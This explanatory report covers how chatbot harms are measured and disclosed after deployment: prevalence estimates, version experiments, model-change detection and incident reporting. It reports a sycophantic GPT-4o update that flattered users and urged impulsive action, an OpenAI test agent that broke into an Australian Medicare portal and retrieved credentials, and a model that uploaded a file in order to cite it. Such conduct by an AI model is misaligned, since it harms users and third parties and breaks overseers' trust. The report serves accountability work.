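An error of one level matters a great deal when the figure of interest is the share of conversations in the top level. The 0.076 per cent corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated 1 per cent of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, those errors alone would have produced about 1,100 severe ratings. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out such an error rate, because under the rule of three, even a perfect result on 50 harmless conversations would only put the rate below about 6 per cent. The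 summaries suggest that many of the severe cases were real, but the study doesn't establish how many.

The screening errors are less worrying. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded about 12 per cent of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on at least one kind of potential. If it missed severe reality distortion at the same rate, correcting for this would raise the estimate from 0.076 to 0.086 per cent.

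Sharma and colleagues were looking for users who submitted to Claude as an authority, sometimes calling it "Master", but their classifier also flagged conversations in which users had ordered Claude to call *them* master. The researchers noticed these false alarms in the summaries because they had clustered the flagged conversations as well as counting them, which is a good reason to do both. They describe their results as a broad picture of patterns and warn against treating them as precise estimates.

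Anthropic's figure of 0.076 per cent and OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent are similar only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis or mania during a week, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude might have distorted somebody's beliefs, whether or not the person was ill. The services, populations and classifiers also differed, so the figures can't be used to confirm each other or to judge which chatbot is safer.

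### What a prevalence figure leaves out

Neither figure shows whether ChatGPT caused anything, since a person may have opened it because she was already manic. To find out whether it made her worse, researchers would need to know how she would have fared without it, which is why some have run randomised studies of chatbot use and well-being.

A trend over time can also have several explanations. Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started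 to send feedback. The increase was also spread over several months instead of arriving with the new models, and the researchers don't attribute it to any particular model.

They used feedback because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. This protects users, but the feedback sample may over-represent problem cases. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of these conversations, and training models on such ratings might make them more common.

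What happened to people afterwards is also unclear. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs in the text that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written and they had sent. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 per cent. They think these figures are probably too low, because people may never notice the harm or never come back to mention it. That is plausible, since most users in the summary of distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. But the researchers checked these classifiers on only a handful of positive examples, so false positives could have made the figures too high. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user who planned to confront her neighbours in one conversation reported in a later one that she had.

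Finally, each count covers one company's service. The disempowerment study left out Claude's business customers and everyone who reaches the model through other companies' products, and OpenAI's estimates cover only ChatGPT. Without access to the conversation data, outside researchers can't extend either count to other channels. Users also move between services. If a company tightens its rules and its most attached users leave for a companion app built on an open-weight model, prevalence on its own service will fall, although those users may be no better off.

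## Comparing model versions in live use

Potentially disempowering conversations became more common around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new models or a change in users caused the increase. A company can separate these explanations by randomly assigning users to the old or new version. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the version is the cause.

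### Running a release as an experiment

In a staged rollout, a developer might give a new version to 1 per cent of users, then to 10 per cent, then to half, and finally to everyone, stopping if something goes wrong. This limits the damage. For the rollout to also be an experiment, the developer has to pick the first users at random and keep each person on the same version. If the first 1 per cent are volunteers, or all live in New Zealand, they may differ from other users in ways that affect the outcome.

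After the final stage of a rollout, no users remain on the old version for comparison. To study slow effects, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, the developer can keep a random 1 or 2 per cent of users on the old version for several months. This costs money because the old model takes up servers, and it is hard to justify if the new version fixes something dangerous. The developer also has to count everyone it assigned to each version, including those who stop using the product. If the new version drives unhappy people away, the remaining users will look more satisfied than the original group was.

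The experiment estimates the effect of one version relative to the other on recorded outcomes. If both versions make lonely users lonelier by the same amount, the difference between them is zero. The comparison also misses effects on people who don't use the model, such as those who receive messages it wrote.

Comparing two model versions is less sensitive to a classifier's false alarms than estimating prevalence is, because false alarms occur with both versions and largely cancel out when the developer subtracts one rate from the other. This works only if the classifier treats both versions alike. A new version that writes more emotionally might set off more false alarms without doing any more harm.

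### How many users it takes

Let p₁ be the share of users with some outcome under the old version and p₂ the share under the new one. The standard approximation for the number of users needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent if the versions don't differ. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance, called its power, of detecting a difference of the assumed size. If the new version raised the weekly share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 per cent to 0.08 per cent, each group would need about 1.2 million users. In that case, the first factor is about 7.85, the bracket is about 0.0015, and the denominator is 0.0001².

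The table compares this with some other invented changes, including one in the wrong refund deadlines from the shop's chatbot.

| Outcome | Old version | New version | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.08% | 1.2 million users |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.10% | 150,000 users |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.14% | 34,000 users |
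| Wrong refund deadline | 3% | 4% | 5,300 conversations |

Even the smallest change in the table would matter, because an increase of 0.01 percentage points among 800 million weekly users is 80,000 more people a week. A company with that many users can easily find the 1.2 million needed in each group to detect it, but most developers and nearly all deployers can't. That figure assumes perfect detection. The earlier example's classifier, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99.9 per cent specificity, would require about 3.2 million users in each group, because false alarms add noise even when they cancel out on average.

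The early stages of a rollout are good for catching obvious failures but not rare ones. A behaviour that affects 0.07 per cent of users would affect about seven of the first 10,000. If the new version doubled that rate, the number would rise to about 14, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran a randomised comparison of this kind before it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, and the results were favourable. The fuller of its two posts about the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), first explains how the company updates models. Staff train a model on good example answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. They test many small changes separately before combining them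 into one candidate.

The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. It also saw some cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

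The candidate then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Its offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable test results and launched the update.

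The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

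OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among personalities, since no single default could suit 500 million people a week. In the second post, OpenAI made more specific commitments. Problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch even if the A/B test looks good, and tests for sycophancy became part of the launch process. OpenAI also planned an optional trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Volunteers can describe problems that nobody thought to measure, but their ratings won't represent those of ordinary users.

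The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the tests overrule the expert testers. The testers were right in this case, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If the testers usually have such doubts, acting on them every time would block many harmless releases.

### Short-term approval as a measure

The A/B test was designed to measure whether people liked the new version, and it may have done so correctly. But OpenAI wanted to know whether the new version was better for them, and people can like flattery that isn't good for them. Someone who asks whether to quit her job and is told she is brave may give the response a thumbs-up that evening and regret her decision months later. Claude users also gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, which fits the same pattern.

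OpenAI had also used ratings to train and test the model. If training teaches a model to earn approval by flattering people, a test that counts approval will give that flattery a high score. The offline evaluations could have been an independent check, but none of those used to decide launches tracked sycophancy.

A larger test would not have solved this, because even millions of thumbs-up ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked the update. If the update had raised the share of flattering replies from 5 to 10 per cent, grading 430 replies from each group for flattery would have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, by the formula above.

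Longer tests help if people get tired of being flattered, but some may enjoy it for years, so measuring long-term satisfaction can still partly reward flattery. A better test would record outcomes that don't depend on the user's approval of the answer, such as whether the model corrects a user's mistake, or whether people still stand by a decision a month later. Corrections are easy to grade, but following up on decisions requires a survey, and people who regret a decision may be more or less willing than others to answer it.

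### Changes nobody announced

OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it. Companies that build products on other companies' models have complained about unannounced changes for years. Willison (2023) asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that kept changing in undocumented ways. He was commenting on a dispute about whether GPT-4 was getting worse, which many users had suspected for months and a study from Stanford and Berkeley seemed to confirm.

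*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the best-known test, the models had to identify whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent in the first version of the study, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

However, all 500 numbers were prime. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 composite numbers, in which the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A change in the model's usual answer had therefore looked like a collapse in ability. The critics made the same objection to the coding test, which failed any answer that contained anything besides code, even if the code was correct. A model gets most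 of its abilities from its initial training, which is too expensive to repeat often. The cheaper fine-tuning that follows can change how it responds to a given prompt.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on the combined set fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The prompt asked the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did this in March, writing 638 characters on average, but in June its responses averaged four characters, about the length of a yes or no.

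The March version may have reached 84 per cent because it recognised the easy composite numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82 per cent of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The critics had chosen composites with no factor below 30, so the 84 per cent does not necessarily contradict their view that all the versions were guessing. Neither side showed that GPT-4 had lost an ability, but the change in its habits could be just as disruptive to a company whose product relied on the old ones.

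The study also did not catch OpenAI changing a model in secret, because the March and June versions had separate labels. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent case that is closer to a secret change, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single name that the provider can reassign to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Such comparisons need a baseline for ordinary variation, since a model may answer the same question differently the next day. When Chen and colleagues repeated questions to the same version, its answers differed 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in another.

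### Testing whether it is still the same model

An outsider who wants to know whether a model has changed can skip the question of quality and look for any change in its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The auditor collects one set of answers from the API and another from a trusted copy of the model, then measures similarity by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. The test statistic is

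average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the API set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If both sets come from the same model, the answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result should be close to zero. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate to learn how far the result could be from zero by chance. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money.

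In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each running one provider's version of a Meta Llama model. Eleven, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. One of Perplexity's differed from the original about as much as a different model would. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

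A model's answers can change without getting worse. On a coding task, the test's measure of distance explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much accuracy differed. The method also needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT or Claude. They can instead compare the API's current outputs with samples they collected earlier. This shows whether the model has changed since then, but not whether it was the right model when they collected the samples.

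Some providers might cheat by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for this case. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor takes one answer per prompt from the API, typically generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, and checks where the API's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

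Running any of these tests hourly would be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) described a much cheaper method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but almost any change to the model shifts their averages. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

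Over more than four months, the team monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the published weights don't change. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. The team asked four providers about some of the suspected changes. Two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, or whether they affected the model, the software or the hardware. The method also requires an API that returns the model's probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints the team could reach on one large marketplace did so.

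In a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes from the output text alone. They use prompts for which two possible first words are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at its least random setting. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and it then gives the same word every time. If both words are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of that happening on all five of five prompts is about one in 1,000, so 15 very short requests make a useful test. The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one, in which the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

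A deployer can use these tests to decide when to rerun its own quality checks, but they don't show whether the change did any harm. They also don't cover chat apps that add their own instructions to the model. In 2025, Grok on X ran with altered system prompts on three occasions. The company blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

### When the model has not changed

Answers can also get worse while the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a drop in Claude's quality to three faults in the systems that run it. The first appeared on 5 August, when 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed traffic made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests.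 Users who had one request sent to the wrong server were likely to have the next sent there too, so some were affected for much longer than others.

The other two faults came from updates on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other triggered a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, which sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options. An older workaround had hidden the compiler fault, and Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem.

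Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the first complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. It had tried changes on small groups first, but its evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, the company announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared.

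Anthropic needed to compare servers to find these faults. Keeping a group of users on an older model would not necessarily have revealed them, since requests to both models could have passed through the same faulty systems. Suppose misrouting doubled the share of bad answers from 5 to 10 per cent, but only for the 0.8 per cent of requests that were misrouted. The overall share would rise from 5 to 5.04 per cent, and detecting that rise would take about 4.7 million graded answers before the change and as many after it. Comparing the two kinds of server would take only about 430 graded answers from each. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

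In April 2026 Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the API was unaffected, so a test of whether it still served the same model would have found nothing wrong. The problems came from three changes to the coding product Claude Code and related tools. In March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, then reversed the change after users objected. Later that month, an update was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but it did so on every turn, which made Claude forgetful. In April a new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with it, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3 per cent drop.

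The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated changes also made the forgetfulness harder to reproduce. One was an internal experiment, and the other altered how the product displayed Claude's reasoning and hid the fault in most sessions that staff tested. Anthropic promised longer trial periods and more gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude less capable. This should expose fewer people to a bad change, but more users will have different combinations of changes at any one time. Engineers can separate the effects only if they record which combination each user had.

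## Incident reports, legal duties and outside access to data

Anthropic chose to publish its accounts of the faults in Claude and Claude Code. When a company stays silent, outsiders mostly learn of harm from journalists, public complaints and court cases. Strauss and colleagues treat lawsuits as early warnings that can help researchers decide what to study first. They cite, for example, the litigation against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. But a lawsuit needs a victim who knows a chatbot was involved and can find a lawyer, and it usually starts long after the harm.

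### Incident databases

Three public collections try to gather such cases. People submit published accounts, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group them into incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news from around the world. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them.

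| Collection | Source of cases | What counts | Who sorts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Published accounts that people submit | Alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | Human editors |
| OECD monitor | Automatic news searches | Incidents that led to harm, and hazards that plausibly could | Mostly software |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | Whatever that database has accepted | A language model, by type of risk and severity |

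Rao and colleagues cite research finding that each database uses its own criteria, and they note that "AI incident" has no clear definition. The databases' totals are therefore not comparable. The MIT tracker and the AI Incident Database contain the same cases, so finding the same trend in both doesn't confirm it.

All three depend heavily on the press. A participant at a NIST workshop complained that the incidents people monitor are "so dependent on news coverage". Newspapers are unlikely to report that a shop's chatbot gives 300 customers a week the wrong refund deadline. A rise in reported incidents could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that editors have become more interested in it.

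Two entries in the AI Incident Database show how little the amount of coverage reveals about an incident. Entry 1707, about an OpenAI agent that got into non-public parts of an Australian government website, has five linked reports. Entry 1275, about a large phishing campaign that impersonated Australian government services, has four, although the campaign was aimed at the public. Its title calls the campaign "purportedly" AI-enhanced, so AI may have had little to do with it.

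Entry 1707 is dated 18 June 2026, the day the agent got in, but the public learned of it only in September. A count of June's incidents made in July would have missed it. The most recent months therefore look safer than they were, and charts of incidents by date need to correct for this delay. The databases are more useful as collections of examples than for tracking the number of incidents over time.

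### Searching reports for signals

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that people can often understand an individual experience only by analysing it together with other people's experiences. Many reporting systems don't do this. A US complaints system that covers banks, for example, focuses on resolving each complaint. By contrast, the people who run the US vaccine database that helped reveal cases of myocarditis after vaccination mainly look for patterns across reports.

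Drug regulators' standard way to look for such patterns is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of reports on one drug that concern a particular side effect with the share for all other drugs. The same calculation would work for AI models. Suppose a public body has collected 10,000 reports about chatbots.

| | Reports on self-harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 2,000 | 3% |
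| Other models | 80 | 8,000 | 1% |

The ratio is

(60 / 2,000) / (80 / 8,000) = 3.

Reports on model A are three times as likely to concern self-harm as reports on the other models. One common rule in drug safety flags a pairing of drug and reaction for review if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, is at least 4. Here the statistic is about 46. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is about 2.2 to 4.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

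Publicity could explain the ratio of 3, however. Suppose model A originally had 1,960 reports, of which 20 concerned self-harm, a share of about 1 per cent, the same as for the other models. A newspaper then describes a teenager's death after conversations with model A, and 40 more people report similar experiences. Model A now has 60 reports of self-harm out of 2,000, and the ratio has risen from 1 to 3 without any change in the model. The 40 new reports may all be true, but users of the other models may have had just as many such experiences and not thought of reporting them.

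A different user base could have the same effect. Suppose only teenagers report self-harm, and it accounts for 5 per cent of their reports on every model. If teenagers file 60 per cent of the reports on model A and 20 per cent of those on the others, self-harm again makes up 3 per cent of reports on model A and 1 per cent on the others. An analyst could calculate the ratio for teenagers alone, which would be 1, but only if the reporting form asks for the user's age.

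Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If model A stopped working for a day and 4,000 people reported the outage, self-harm would make up 60 of 6,000 reports, or 1 per cent, and the ratio would drop back to 1.

The ratio's main advantage is that it doesn't require the number of users, which drug regulators often don't know either. It also isn't affected by a general readiness to complain, because reporting everything twice as often doesn't change the shares. But without the number of users, nobody can calculate a rate. If model A has 60 million users and the other models have 40 million between them, model A has one self-harm report per million users and the others have two, so model A has the lower rate despite its ratio of 3. If model A has only 6 million users, its rate is ten per million, five times that of the others.

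Even these would be rates of reporting rather than rates of harm, because most people who are harmed never file a report. Regulators therefore use the ratio to choose which cases experts should examine. For a drug, the experts would look at medical records, but for a chatbot they would need the conversations, which the developer or the user has.

AI also lacks the large, uniform collection of reports that the method needs. Research cited by Rao and colleagues found no central body to report AI flaws to. A regulator could create one, but it would have to persuade users to report ordinary failures as well as shocking ones, because the ordinary reports provide the comparison.

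### Finding the groups that are harmed

A reporting system can also reveal that one group of users is worse off than another. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai et al., 2025) presents a method that looks for such groups as reports come in, by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the population that the system affects. In tests on data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method found groups that researchers already knew to be at a disadvantage, using only a fraction of the data behind the original discoveries.

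Suppose that under-18s are 10 per cent of a chatbot's users but file 30 per cent of the reports of harm. Per user, they file almost four times as many reports as adults do. If both groups are equally likely to report a harm, under-18s also experience harm almost four times as often. If under-18s are twice as likely to report it, they experience it just under twice as often. Reports alone can't distinguish between these cases, so using them to compare rates of harm requires assumptions about how likely each group is to report.

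Analysts want to check the data after every report, but repeating an ordinary statistical test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will almost certainly produce a false alarm eventually. Sequential tests, such as those Dai and colleagues use, avoid this problem.

Such a test works like a bet. An analyst starts with £1. Each report from an under-18 multiplies her money by 2.8, and each report from an adult multiplies it by 0.8. If under-18s file 10 per cent of the reports, in line with their share of users, the bet is fair, since 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. The chance that she will ever reach £20 is then at most 5 per cent, however long she plays. If under-18s file 30 per cent of the reports, she will typically reach £20 after 20 to 25 reports. If she bets on ten groups at once, she should raise the target to £200 for each to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent. She would then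 typically need fewer than 40 reports to detect the excess among under-18s.

So a problem confined to one group could show up before it stands out in the overall total. But the analyst has to know that under-18s are 10 per cent of users, and the company may be the only one with that figure. If their true share is 30 per cent, there is no disparity.

### The Medicare breach

These methods are useful only once somebody reports a problem. In the case covered by entry 1707 of the AI Incident Database, reporting the problem took almost three months, and government documents record most of the steps.

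In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

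OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the agent's breach occurred during "internal training and evaluation". The company described the model as experimental, for internal use only and not intended for public release, as quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), and said that it lacked the full set of safeguards in public products. The incident was therefore a failure to monitor a model under test rather than a released product. But the website was real, and a released agent that did the same thing would raise the same problem of who should inform whom.

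The table uses Australian dates, on which the breach happened early on 19 June. It was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
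| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 92 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay before notification as 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Even with both dates in the same time zone, OpenAI took longer to discover the breach than to report it. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by about 26 days, but Services Australia would still have heard nothing for eight weeks.

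OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face in July had prompted it to search billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company says in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that its continuing review costs more than $500,000 a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents.

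Kwon said OpenAI waited four weeks between discovery and notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Despite the extra time, OpenAI's email mistakenly said it had no evidence of the model accessing credentials, which its later public statement listed among the things the model had retrieved. The company now says it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. That seems right for break-ins, because a website's owner can fix a security hole without knowing why an agent used it, although the owner will need corrections later.

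OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox where members of the public report security weaknesses, and staff there took a day and a half to notice it. This was partly carelessness, but Rao and colleagues had already recorded uncertainty about the correct channel. One workshop participant asked where to report a model's behaviour, as distinct from an ordinary security vulnerability, and said this was "unclear still". The Medicare breach involved both a model's behaviour and an ordinary security vulnerability.

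There are signs of improvement. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet contact. He said this allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. Outsiders can't check either company's statements without access to the records.

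### Voluntary disclosure

A week after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists targets of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation.

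OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for complex cases, including those in which the company may have to notify someone outside it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed the Hugging Face attack would have been treated as a complex case. The Medicare breach presumably would have been too. The framework is therefore least strict about timing in the cases outsiders most need to hear about, although OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately.

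The framework still revealed cases that were unknown to outsiders. In October 2025, a model couldn't find a source to cite, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The public learned of it 11 months later. OpenAI has warned that the reports don't show how often such incidents happen, a limitation they share with the incident databases.

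Voluntary disclosure depends on what the company judges worth disclosing, and sometimes on the press. OpenAI discussed another case, which it calls the "wiki incident", only after Reuters had written about it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some developers to report incidents. The table shows the state of these laws as of December 2026.

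| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The authority in the country where the incident happened | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No routine publication |
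| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's annual reports |

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI system can be an indirect cause, so the definition could in principle cover a suicide to which a chatbot had contributed, although somebody would have to establish at least a reasonable likelihood that it did.

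Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies can therefore report an incident before they fully understand it, which OpenAI failed to do in Australia.

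Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, including data from deployers. This matters because the reporting deadline in Article 73 starts only when a provider becomes aware of an incident, and a provider that doesn't monitor its system may never learn of one. The laws in California and New York focus on extreme risks and contain no equally broad duty to monitor ordinary performance.

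But Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect yet. According to the National Law Review, the EU's Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A shop's refund chatbot would normally be in neither group.

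California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one incident
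- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's amended law covers broadly the same incidents but has a shorter general deadline.

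SB 53 can apply to models that a company uses only internally, so the Medicare agent was not exempt just because OpenAI had never released it. But the breach fits none of the four descriptions well. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars, and the agent broke into somebody else's website but is not reported to have deceived OpenAI. The EU rules also fit poorly, since the model was not on the European market and the website was in Australia. None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia anything. Even where they apply, the developer reports to a government office, and the owner of a damaged website may hear later or not at all.

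The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI and plans AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI supports mandatory reporting, which Kwon said would set clear expectations. A company that already discloses its incidents has an interest in such a law because it would require competitors to do the same.

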